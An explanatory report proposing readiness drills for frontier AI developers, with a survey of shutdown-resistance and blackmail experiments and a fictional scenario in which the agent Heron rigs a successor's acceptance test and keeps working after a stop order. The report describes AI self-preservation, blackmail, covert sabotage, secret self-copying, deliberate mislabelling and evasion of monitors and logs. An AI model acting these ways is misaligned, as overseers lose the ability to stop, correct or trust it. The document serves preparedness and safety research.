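# Readiness drills for frontier AI developers: self-preservation tabletops, capability-jump red-teaming, and shutdown and recovery tests

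## Readiness drills and how they differ from other safety tests

A readiness drill is a planned rehearsal in which people talk through or act out their response to an emergency, while observers note where the procedures, equipment or people fail. Hospitals and power stations hold such drills routinely. An emergency at an AI company is unusual because the source of the trouble may be the company's own product, still running and able to act. A drill tests whether the company could stop its system in difficult conditions, such as when the right manager is on a plane and the logs are ambiguous.

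Frontier developers are the companies that train and run the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the emergency their drills rehearse is loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, defines this as a situation in which human oversight no longer adequately constrains a general-purpose AI system that acts on its own, with possibly catastrophic results. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the stricter definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which nobody controls the system and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. RAND's definition suits a company's drills better because it includes incidents that staff contain quickly. Under the stricter one, a company that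 takes a misbehaving model offline within the hour has not lost control, yet that hour is what its staff most need to rehearse. California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both refer to loss of control, but policymakers still lack a shared and usable definition, as Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) points out.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on severe risks. It sets out the levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds, at which the company will add safeguards, and what those safeguards will be. The first frameworks appeared in September 2023, and twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required every large frontier developer to publish a framework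 and follow it, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

### Evaluations, red teams, audits and plans

Developers already run many safety tests, and a readiness drill is easy to mistake for one of them. Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, starts copying its own files to a server it is not authorized to use.

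A capability evaluation, run months earlier, would have measured whether the model could do this. Evaluators set the model tasks and score the results, and under a safety framework a score above a threshold triggers extra safeguards. Because the evaluation tests only the model, it doesn't show whether anyone at the company would notice the copying on a Sunday.

A red team is a group told to find weaknesses by acting as an adversary would. The team attacks the model or the safeguards around it and reports which attacks worked. In this example, its members might try to coax the agent into copying itself, or look for the gap in the network rules that let the files out.

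An ordinary audit checks records against rules, such as whether a company ran the evaluations it promised and logged what it said it would. Brundage (2026) describes a broader kind of audit for frontier AI, in which outsiders judge whether a developer's safety claims are accurate and its practices meet the relevant standards. Such an auditor might well ask to watch a drill. But a company can pass a review of its documents without anyone having tried to carry out the procedures in them. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for instance, grades the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria, but even a perfect grade would apply only to the written framework.

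An incident response plan sets out whom the engineer on duty should call and which of the agent's permissions to revoke first. A drill tests the plan by making people use it. Ordinary government computing uses similar exercises. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the American agency that runs the Medicare and Medicaid health programmes, requires a contingency plan for its information systems, and its *Information System Contingency Plan (ISCP) Exercise Handbook* explains how to exercise those plans every year to find their deficiencies.

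Readiness drills are hardest to distinguish from red-teaming. *The Case for Practicing Response Before You Need It* (2026), by the security consultancy SpecterOps, describes clients whose staff correctly spotted malicious traffic from the consultants' red team. The clients' process for blocking the domain then took 24 to 48 hours, by which time the red team had moved to another domain and carried on undetected. This was a drill as well as a red-team exercise because the consultants timed the defenders and judged their process, in addition to reporting how they got in. Similarly, a red-team exercise at an AI developer becomes a drill when the developer's own response is also timed and reported.

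### Talking and doing

Emergency managers have established terms for rehearsals, and AI developers can borrow most of them. *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), the exercise doctrine of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), divides exercises into discussion-based ones, in which people talk, and operations-based ones, in which they respond in real time, for example by raising the alarm or mobilising staff and equipment.

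The best-known discussion-based exercise is the tabletop, in which the people responsible talk through an unfolding scenario and state their decisions without touching live systems. A facilitator describes an event at a simulated point in time, presents the group with problems, and occasionally adds an inject, a new piece of information that forces a decision. Twenty minutes into the self-copying agent scenario, the inject might be a note that a second data centre shows the same traffic, or that a journalist has called. FEMA wants participants to understand that the setting is no-fault, since people who fear blame will recite the plan instead of admitting that they have never read it.

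FEMA's operations-based family has three members of rising cost:

- A drill, in FEMA's narrow sense, checks a single operation or function against an established standard.
- A functional exercise puts managers and their staff under realistic time pressure, but usually only simulates the movement of people and equipment.
- A full-scale exercise moves them for real, often across several organisations.

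FEMA's "drill" is much narrower than "readiness drill", which also covers tabletops. For the larger operations-based exercises, planners write a master list of events beforehand. The list gives the sender of each inject, the player who should receive it and the expected response. Planners also keep a few injects in reserve in case play stalls.

Exercises of both kinds should end in an after-action report, a written record of what the planners expected, what happened, why, and what the organisation will fix, with a named person and a date for each fix. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) is one such report, on an AI scenario that RAND ran four times. It is a useful model of the format, but it provides little evidence of how a developer would perform, because the players acted as a committee of the US National Security Council and recommended a government response.

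The choice between the families is largely a trade-off between realism and disruption. A tabletop takes a few hours of senior people's time and breaks nothing, but participants only have to say what they would do. A writer in the Disaster Recovery Journal, a trade publication, calls the usual conference-room exercise a "dangerous placebo", because everybody in the room has perfect information and nobody is tired. That is harsh, but SpecterOps' story supports part of it. In a tabletop, somebody would have said "we block the domain", the facilitator would have accepted the answer, and the delay of a day or two would have stayed hidden. An operations-based exercise can expose the delay, but it is more disruptive. If an AI developer stops live systems, customers lose service, training jobs lose work, and a clumsy restart can cause another incident. FEMA advises building up through a series of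 increasingly complex exercises that share a common set of priorities.

### Three drills and a calendar

A programme for a frontier developer could combine three drills.

| Drill | Interval | Who takes part | Live systems touched? | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation tabletop | Every three months | Executives; safety, security, legal and communications leads | No | Who decides to stop a model that resists, and on what evidence? |
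| Capability-jump red-team exercise | Every six months | Red team, evaluators, the staff responsible for safeguards | In part: a real model in an isolated setting | Would the company notice a sudden gain in ability and respond in time? |
| Shutdown and recovery test | Every year | Infrastructure and security engineers, on-call staff, the executive who authorises the stop | Yes | Can the company stop everything, and restart from a version it has reason to trust? |

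Self-preservation here means behaviour that keeps a model running or unmodified, even though nobody trained or told it to behave that way. A capability jump is a gain in ability that is larger than the developer forecast, or that takes a model past a capability threshold before the matching safeguards are ready.

This calendar is a proposal, and no published standard appears to prescribe these three drills at these intervals. RAND recommends that developers hold regular training exercises, but its summary gives no interval. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) likewise ask the US government for "regular drills" in *AI Emergency Preparedness*. The yearly test has the best precedent, though it comes from ordinary computing. The Medicare agency holds annual exercises, and in Stanford's *UIT Annual Disaster Recovery Exercise*, the university's technology department switches critical services to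 backup systems in the cloud each year and measures the recovery against target times. Unlike a test of an AI system, Stanford's exercise does not have to account for a service that might resist the switch. The shorter intervals rest on little more than the assumption that a company can afford to run cheap exercises more often than expensive ones.

### The case for drilling

The argument has three premises, and they are not equally secure.

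*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that safety frameworks rely heavily on prevention, through evaluations, conditions for release and limits on use, and tacitly assume that it will work. In a complex system, even prevention that is 99 per cent reliable is unlikely to contain everything. Critics might still object that a developer could spend the money for drills on better prevention instead. Zhang and colleagues lean towards this view when they say that they care more about fire-resistant building codes than about fire escapes. Mengesha grants that prevention still comes first where the stakes are existential, but argues that so little has gone into response that further effort may achieve more there than in prevention. This is plausible for a company that has never held a drill, but becomes less so with each drill it holds.

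Another premise is that parts of a response can fail without anybody noticing. RAND's report supports this, identifying gaps at three points in the response.

Detection comes first. Governments and companies have no agreed list of warning signs. They rely on pre-release tests and developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking, and models may behave differently during tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has since proposed seven indicators, including scheming, manipulation and deception. Staff can use such a list to know what to look for, but each company must still decide who watches for these signs and what happens when someone sees one.

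Escalation means passing a problem up to someone with the authority to act. RAND found no consistent approach to it across the industry's frameworks, and no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. An engineer who saw an agent copying its files would have to decide for herself whether the incident was serious enough to trigger that response.

Ordinary computer security tools, such as firewalls and malware detection, are essential for containment but may not be enough, and any measure may come too late if the system has already gained control of substantial resources. Gruetzemacher adds that a company that lifts containment before removing the threat has to start again. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, existing incident response frameworks largely don't cover incidents that stem from a model's own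 misaligned behaviour, and responders need playbooks for decisions specific to AI, such as when to freeze a model's training or go back to an earlier version.

Normal operations use few of these emergency procedures, so a fault in one can go unnoticed for years. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025) lists one company as able to return a deployed model to a previous version worldwide within 12 hours. The company may be able to do this, but the figure is an estimate until someone has timed a worldwide rollback. SpecterOps sells exercises and so has an interest in promoting them, but it is right to call a playbook that nobody has exercised "a hypothesis".

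The last premise is that rehearsal finds some of these faults without too much effort or disruption. *AI Security Priorities* recommends both tabletop and operational exercises because they should expose gaps in playbooks, clarify who has the authority to decide, and give responders practice. These are informed expectations, and showing that drills improve a real response is a separate, harder task.

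How much a drill can find also depends on the kind of gap being tested. Escalation is an organisational problem, and an afternoon's tabletop exercise may well reveal that two executives each believe the other gives the order. Detection is partly a scientific problem, so while a drill can show that an alert reached nobody, it cannot show that a model that behaves well whenever it is observed would have triggered the alert.

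For containment, the answer depends on whether the loss of control is accidental or adversarial, a distinction Gruetzemacher draws. Accidents, such as many agents interacting faster than people can follow, call for circuit-breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that engineers install in advance. A company can test these much as it tests a fire alarm. An adversarial system adapts to each countermeasure, so people must authorise a series of escalating steps against it, and the company can rehearse those decisions. But the opponent in the rehearsal will be a script, a red team or a model instructed to resist, and any of these may be much easier to beat than a real adversarial system.

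## What self-preservation means in an AI model, and what experiments show

Anyone who scripts the resisting model in a drill needs to know how real models respond when told to stop. Researchers have tested this repeatedly since 2025, but they use the same terms for quite different behaviour.

Emergent self-preservation, the behaviour that the quarterly tabletop rehearses, refers only to what a model does. A model can keep itself running or unmodified without having anything like a wish to survive. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) had a small model choose between KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios. It likewise counts a KEEP answer as shutdown avoidance, but not as proof of an objective, a motive or an intention.

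The word "emergent" excludes models that researchers have deliberately made self-preserving. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained to value their own continued operation. In one response to the question "Are you alive?", the model wrote that it was not biologically alive, then explained what would be lost if it were shut down. Such models help researchers study the behaviour, but they provide no evidence that it arises by itself.

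Shutdown resistance, in which a model interferes with an instruction or mechanism meant to stop it, is the measurable part of self-preservation. Researchers often use a broader definition. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes pleading, bargaining, playing on the user's guilt and asking for a backup copy, but treats gratitude and farewells as graceful acceptance. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) is broader still, and includes arguing against replacement by citing transition risks, sunk costs or the loss of institutional memory.

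The objections in that last category may be sound. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem by casting a model as the system in use, as the candidate to replace it, or as a neutral adviser. According to *Existential Indifference* (2026), the method infers self-preservation when a model invents switching costs to defend its own position but dismisses equivalent costs when it is the candidate. Even a self-preserving objection leaves the decision with the human. A model that keeps working after a stop order has failed to comply, which is more serious, and one that disables the stop mechanism has resisted in the full sense.

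### Four other explanations

When a coding agent keeps working after an engineer tells it to stop, self-preservation is one possible explanation, but usually not the first to consider.

The agent may resist shutdown only because it is trying to finish its task. It has been told to repair a program, and stopping would leave the program broken. Researchers can test this explanation by letting the agent finish before they tell it to stop. If it then stops without resisting, the unfinished work was probably the cause of the earlier resistance.

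The agent may also have misread an ambiguous instruction. It may have been told both to do the job and to stop, but not which order takes priority. Or it may be unable to tell whether the stop order came from its operator or from an outsider who planted the text in a file. Testers can check for this by stating plainly which order takes priority and giving the agent a way to verify the sender.

Role-play is harder to rule out. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off, and a test that resembles one of these stories may prompt a model to act out the rest. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) describes training a model on documents about the company's written principles for its Claude models, together with fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. This cut the model's rate of blackmail in a shutdown test from 65 to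 19 per cent, although the training material was unrelated to the test. The result is indirect evidence that stories in earlier training data may have contributed to the behaviour. Even if a model is role-playing, it can do serious damage when it has permission to act on real systems.

The last possibility is an ordinary software fault, in which the stop signal never reached the agent or the agent's reply was garbled. In Apollo Research's playbook, Stix and colleagues distinguish "pure malfunctions" from misalignment and expect occasional malfunctions even if the alignment problem is solved.

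In the first hour of an incident, the right response may be to cut the agent's access whichever of these explanations is correct. The explanation matters more afterwards, when staff must decide whether to reword an instruction, repair a server or withdraw the model.

### Why theorists expected it

The theoretical argument that AI agents will tend to preserve themselves is older than today's language models. Stephen Omohundro made it in 2008, and in 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom put it in its usual form, the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims would improve an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. Staying in operation is an obvious candidate, since an agent that is switched off can do nothing further towards its goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the argument in steps: self-preservation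 raises the chance of success for many goals, so agents with those goals will probably pursue it, so they will probably avoid shutdown. He objects mainly to the first inference, because an agent may have several goals at once, including respect for what people want, and self-preservation may serve one of them while damaging another. Nobody can conclude that an agent will resist shutdown without knowing its goals and how it weighs them.

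Formal versions of the argument have similar limits. The philosopher Elliott Thornley considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone or make someone more or less likely to press it. On six assumptions, he proves that the agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers the prospects it expects with the button unpressed, and will reliably seek the press if it prefers those it expects with the button pressed. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has tampered with the button, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent trained to be averse to tampering itself. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects to another set of theorems, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values is a poor guide to what it will do with the values it has. The theory is a good reason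 to test for shutdown resistance, but it can't be used to estimate how often resistance will occur.

### Palisade's experiment and the dispute over instructions

The best-known test comes from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of maths problems, which the models had to request one at a time. Partway through, a message warned the model that its next request would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. In the initial trials, according to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 when it was told to allow it.

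The full study ran to more than 100,000 trials. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models tested, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs when they had no instruction to allow it. He finds this unsurprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think that the shutdown would do more than interrupt it. Adding a sentence to the user's message telling the model to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs when the message explained that the order applied even if it interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

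Other accounts give higher figures for models told not to interfere with shutdown. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* puts Grok 4 at about 90 per cent even with the strengthened wording, and *Existential Indifference* gives 97 per cent as the highest rate for any model with explicit instructions. The placement of the instruction may explain part of the difference. Palisade found more resistance when the instruction was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions and comes before any user input, than when it was in the user's message. This is awkward because a company would naturally put a rule about shutdown in the system prompt.

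Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind replied in 2025 that the models were confused about their instructions and that the test provided little evidence of a survival drive. When they told three leading models that the shutdown took precedence and that complying meant continuing to request the next problem, resistance disappeared. Thorstad notes that it stayed at zero when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them after a wipe, whereas Palisade had seen more resistance from models that expected never to run again. Every model also complied when the DeepMind researchers sent the shutdown order after it had handed in its answers. This is the check for task completion described above, and the result points clearly to the unfinished task as the cause of the resistance.

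A small independent replication supports the reply. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, published a one-week project in which a participant reran Palisade's code on OpenAI's o4-mini. The model resisted shutdown in about 15 per cent of 100 runs, compared with 23.4 per cent in Palisade's larger sample. It never resisted in another 100 runs with instructions modelled on DeepMind's. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent, and o4-mini is now an old model.

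The reply refutes the claim that these models had a survival drive, but Palisade's paper does not depend on that claim. Its title, *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, already attributes the resistance to the task. The reply is less convincing as reassurance, because an instruction can outweigh the task without removing the reason to resist, and a developer cannot foresee every situation in which a model will need such an instruction. How well instructions work depends on where the model's goal comes from. If it comes from the prompt, the developer can remove much of the problem by adding to every prompt that shutdown comes first. That may not be enough if training has left the model with a goal that persists across sessions. Palisade's maths problems provide evidence only about goals that come from the prompt.

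### A harder test on current models

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, examined the same question in models in use in 2026. They took records of agents at work, inserted a stop request at ten points in each, and noted what the model did next. The records covered 50 repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified), 50 command-line jobs (Terminal-Bench 2), and 50 sessions between human developers and coding agents (SWE-chat). Testing seven models with six wordings of the request produced 63,000 trials. The agent could ask for a check of the request's digital signature to confirm that it was genuine.

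On average, models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of trials on the software repairs, 3.6 per cent on the command-line jobs and 1.4 per cent on the developers' sessions. Rates varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3 per cent in any collection, while Qwen 3.8 27B, a smaller model that anyone can download, reached 11.7 per cent on the command-line jobs.

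The researchers also ran the test without any means of verification, and separately planted false stop requests in data that the agents read during their work. In this last case the correct response is to carry on. These are the results for the command-line jobs:

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check available | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
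| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

This evidence fits DeepMind's explanation fairly well. Fable 5's resistance rate fell from 23 per cent to zero once it could check the order, which suggests that much of what looks like defiance is doubt about who is speaking. A model that stops when anybody tells it to is no safer, since an outsider could halt a company's agents with a planted request.

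But clear authority did not eliminate the behaviour. In the developers' sessions, 60.8 per cent of the failures came after the agent had received confirmation that the order was genuine. In about a quarter of the failures in those sessions, the agent said that the task came first. In one case, Kimi K3 was ordered to stop because its budget was running out, and it hurried to apply its fix. None of the main categories of stated reason concerns the model's own survival, but the residual category could include such reasons, and a model's stated reason may not be the actual cause.

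The figures are also an imperfect measure of resistance. The test allowed "defer" as a reply, and 18.5 per cent of the failures in the developers' sessions came from agents that agreed to stop and then chose "defer", which looks more like a mistake than resistance. But an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending the order to stop would get a perfect score. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they tested only goals supplied in the prompt, so the central question in the DeepMind dispute remains open.

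### Blackmail and its successors

In the scenario that first drew attention in Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 had access to fictional company emails. The emails implied that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair unless the replacement was called off. Anthropic then tested 16 models from several developers, according to Willison's post *Agentic Misalignment* on his software blog. VentureBeat reported blackmail rates of 65 to 96 per cent among the leading models. The scenario left the model no other way to achieve its assigned goal, so these rates cannot serve as estimates for ordinary use.

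Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the same evaluation. It attributes the earlier behaviour mainly to tendencies that the models acquired in their initial training on text and that later safety training, then mostly ordinary chat, failed to remove. If that is right, the behaviour was emergent in the proper sense. The improved results call for some caution, because models can behave better when they recognise a test. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found that suppressing this recognition inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised its blackmail rate from 0 to about 7 per cent. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage on several companies' models, got mostly refusals, and concluded that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

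Lynch and colleagues searched for such scenarios and ran each model 20 times in each one. One scenario concerns modification, which is half of the definition but is left out of shutdown tests. A model acted as a research agent on a fictional project to train away part of a model's ability to report on itself, after its objections had failed. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11. Of the other eleven models, only Kimi K2.6 acted covertly, and only once, although most of them sometimes blocked or altered the work openly. In a separate simulation, Gemini was instructed to accept shutdown gracefully, but it made unauthorised copies of its memory files and kept one of them secret from the operator. This is the closest result in this literature to what a layman would imagine as self-preservation, but it is a single case from a deliberate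 search for failures.

Another experiment in the same study better isolates the cause. Models had to label records in which another model had refused an instruction, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". When told that this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 per cent of 90 calls. When the penalty was attached to the opposite label, the rate fell to 16.7 per cent. The records were the same, so the stated consequence caused the change. A stricter definition of the label cut the wrong answers to 6.7 per cent, but the model then returned no valid label in three-quarters of calls, mostly because it declined to choose. As in the Palisade dispute, clearer instructions removed most of the bad behaviour but did not resolve the underlying conflict.

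Models may also protect each other. Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when they knew other models existed in the scenario. The researchers suggest that the models may be reproducing human loyalties from their training data, or may be generally averse to harming other agents. Either way, a company that uses one model to help shut down another should not assume the helper is neutral.

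### What a scenario writer may assume

The best-supported starting point for a drill is a scenario in which an agent receives a genuine order to stop and carries on with its work. In replays of ordinary programming tasks, current models do this at rates from almost zero to more than one in ten when they can verify the order, and at considerably higher rates when they can't. In the trials without verification, Biyani and colleagues found that 77 per cent of the failures involved no refusal or request for delay, so a scenario should not depend on the agent announcing that it will disobey. Drills can also vary the wording of the order. In those trials, a warning about the token budget (the allowance of text an agent may process) produced the most failures, and an order in the name of a human overseer produced the fewest.

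AI models have interfered with a shutdown mechanism, resorted to blackmail, secretly copied themselves and carried out covert sabotage, but only in tests that gave them a goal that conflicted with the stop order or were built to provoke misconduct. Scenario writers can fairly use these behaviours as severe cases. The script should leave out the rates from those tests, because participants will take a figure such as 96 per cent as a forecast.

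A model might hold a lasting goal of survival across sessions, or manipulate its operators so that they never send a stop order, but both possibilities remain conjecture. Thorstad points out that Palisade also did not test resistance where the model's actions would cause serious harm. A drill may include these possibilities, since companies also rehearse for events that have never happened, but the planners should mark them as assumptions in both the script and the after-action report.

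## The quarterly tabletop exercise on self-preservation

In the quarterly tabletop, the people who would have to respond to a self-preserving model practice deciding, on incomplete evidence, whether to stop it. The exercise takes about half a working day. Developers can borrow the format from an exercise the US government has already run, but they need a different scenario because the AI system is now the suspected source of the incident.

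### The CISA exercise as a template

In June 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts spent four hours on a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*. Microsoft hosted the event in Virginia, and OpenAI and Nvidia took part, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024).

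CISA withheld the details at the time but has since published the scenario document. WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* reports that the document has three modules, each with injects, discussion questions and desired outcomes, and encourages security staff at water utilities to consider it for their own exercises. A developer can copy this structure. The questions keep the group on the decision that each inject forces, and observers can judge the discussion against outcomes set in advance, which makes them less likely to mistake a lively conversation for a successful exercise.

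CISA ran a second exercise to test a draft of its AI incident playbook, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. A developer should likewise use its exercise to test a real document, most obviously its containment plan. This protocol, written in advance, sets out which of a model's permissions staff will revoke, and when they will take it offline, if they catch it undermining control.

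A self-preservation scenario has to depart from the template in several ways. A CISA official told CyberScoop that an AI incident could mean an AI system is in jeopardy or another system created by an AI is under threat. Defenders in such a case can usually trust their own tools and want the intruder out as soon as possible. A developer investigating its own agent may be reading records the agent could have altered, and stopping the agent also stops the company's work. CISA's objectives mostly concern sharing information between companies and government, but most of the hard decisions in a self-preservation incident come before anyone outside the company knows about it.

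CISA's *Facilitator / Evaluator Handbook* (2020) tells planners to keep the handbook from the players because it contains the scenario. At an AI developer, internal agents may also be able to read the script if it is on a shared drive. The script describes how staff would detect and stop a misbehaving agent, so planners should store it where no agent has access.

### Objective, people and rules

FEMA's exercise doctrine, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program*, asks for objectives that are specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. In its example, city staff issue a public alert within 15 minutes of learning of a chemical spill. A developer's equivalent might be: "Within 30 minutes of the first alarm, the person with authority under the containment plan decides whether to suspend the agent, and records the reason." An objective such as "improve awareness of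 loss of control" is too vague for an observer to check.

The exercise needs eight roles:

- The incident commander runs the response, assigns tasks and keeps the log of decisions.
- The research lead explains what the model can do and which innocent explanations fit the evidence.
- The security lead is responsible for access, credentials and the preservation of records.
- Legal counsel identifies duties to report.
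- The communications lead drafts what staff, customers and journalists would hear.
- An executive with authority to stop the model makes the expensive decisions.
- A board observer watches and says nothing until the debrief.
- An independent facilitator presents the injects, asks the questions and keeps time.

The commander and the executive should be different people, because someone busy coordinating six colleagues will find it hard to weigh a costly shutdown calmly. If the company can't name the executive when it sends out the invitations, that gap counts as the first finding of the exercise.

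An independent facilitator is harder to arrange. An outsider can press the chief executive for an answer, but may not notice when a technical answer is nonsense. CISA suggests adding co-facilitators who know the local plans and procedures, so a company could pair an outsider with one of its own engineers from a team that doesn't build the model. Having a board observer is also a compromise, because directors need to see how management decides, but managers may be less frank in front of the people who set their pay. The usual no-fault rule helps only if the board also accepts it.

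One or two evaluators should also take notes. CISA tells them not to prompt players or answer questions for them.

The facilitator should explain the rules at the start. Players may use only information from the injects, and each decision has a time limit. Anyone who says "we would revoke its access" must name the person who would do it and the tool they would use, and open the relevant page of the containment plan. The planners should also decide in advance what the agent really did and seal the answer, so that the facilitator doesn't improvise evidence to suit the discussion. They can vary the answer from quarter to quarter between an accident, a deliberate act and a false alarm, so that players don't learn to assume the agent acted deliberately.

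### A scenario in six injects

The following scenario is fictional. Heron is an internal agent that maintains the software a developer uses to build and release its models. A successor will replace Heron tonight if it passes an acceptance test. In the script, Heron first acts in a way that has an innocent explanation. It then keeps working after a genuine order to stop, which is the behaviour with the strongest experimental support.

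At 14:10 on a Tuesday, the monitor, a program that checks agents' actions for suspicious ones, flags a Heron session. Heron tightened a limit in the acceptance test for its successor, which then failed, so the scheduling software postponed the replacement by a week. Heron's note on the change says that the old limit let faulty software through, which is true. The group must decide whether to open an incident. This inject exposes the lack of an agreed trigger for opening one, which Somani and colleagues found across the industry. The decision is hard even with hindsight. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which collects public reports of misbehaving agents, found that many contained too little information to grade easily. "We would keep an eye on it" counts as a decision only if somebody says who will watch and what would change their mind.

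By 14:50 an engineer has told Heron to leave the release software alone. Heron has confirmed, but two jobs it started are still running, and one of them holds credentials for the release system. The facilitator should ask who may suspend Heron across the whole company and have every player write down a name before anyone speaks, since otherwise the most senior person will answer and the rest will agree. Comparing the written names is a more reliable way to find unclear authority than an hour's discussion.

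A call from the sales department at 15:30 tests how the executive responds to commercial pressure. Heron is preparing a release that the company has promised to its largest customer by nine the next morning, and suspending Heron would delay the release by two days. The executive must suspend Heron, restrict it or let it continue, and give her reasons. The facilitator can then ask what she would have done if there were no customer waiting. If her answer changes, the group should discuss whether the containment plan allows contracts to influence the decision.

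At 16:20 the security team reports that Heron has taken 40,000 actions this week, too many to read by hand. The team's analysis assistant runs on the same model as Heron, and a second model, from another company, refuses to examine the files because they look like attack code. The group has to choose which model may investigate, and may discover that it relies on the model under investigation. The refusal is based on a real case. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was investigating an attack by AI agents that had broken out of a test. The safety filters of the AI tools it tried couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own servers, according to Allens (2026), an Australian law firm. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, asks companies whether they could make such a switch without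 going through procurement. In experiments, models have sometimes acted to protect other models, so a developer should also have people check a sample of any AI investigator's work by hand.

At 17:15 the team finds that the logs from 13:20 to 14:05 are missing. Heron's account had permission to write to the log store, but engineers also upgraded the storage that afternoon. The group must decide whether to keep or lift the restrictions on Heron. SANS asks whether a company could prove that nobody had tampered with its files, or only say that it had found no evidence of tampering. In this scenario the group can only say that it has found no evidence, and a tired group may treat that as proof that nobody tampered with the logs.

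The last inject arrives at 18:30. A cloud supplier writes that one of the developer's accounts tried to copy very large files to outside storage at 13:50, during the gap in the logs, and asks whether there has been a security incident. The group must decide whom to notify, what to tell them and who signs the message. Legal counsel should have the relevant texts to hand. California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report, and the European code of practice treats it as a systemic risk, as Apollo Research notes. Counsel's job is to argue whether Heron's conduct meets either legal definition, but the group may have to decide before the facts are clear. The likely weakness is a plan that starts only "once the cause has been established". According to an Axios report that the news site Ya Libnan reposted as *AI companies plot “the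 day after”* (2026), the companies' private planning for an AI catastrophe focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, which may be sensible but doesn't help counsel answer the supplier.

Planners need two versions of the later injects. For instance, if the executive left Heron running at 15:30, the 17:15 inject should add that the release is now ready to go out.

### When the alarm is probably false

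The 14:10 alarm is hard to judge because most of a good monitor's alarms can still be false. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 session in 1,000 involves real misconduct, and that the monitor catches 90 per cent of these sessions but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. A company would have to measure its own rates.

In 100,000 sessions, 100 involve misconduct, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 innocent sessions. Of the 1,089 flags in total, 90 are real, or about 8 per cent. As a formula:

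P(real | flag) = (0.001 × 0.90) / (0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.083

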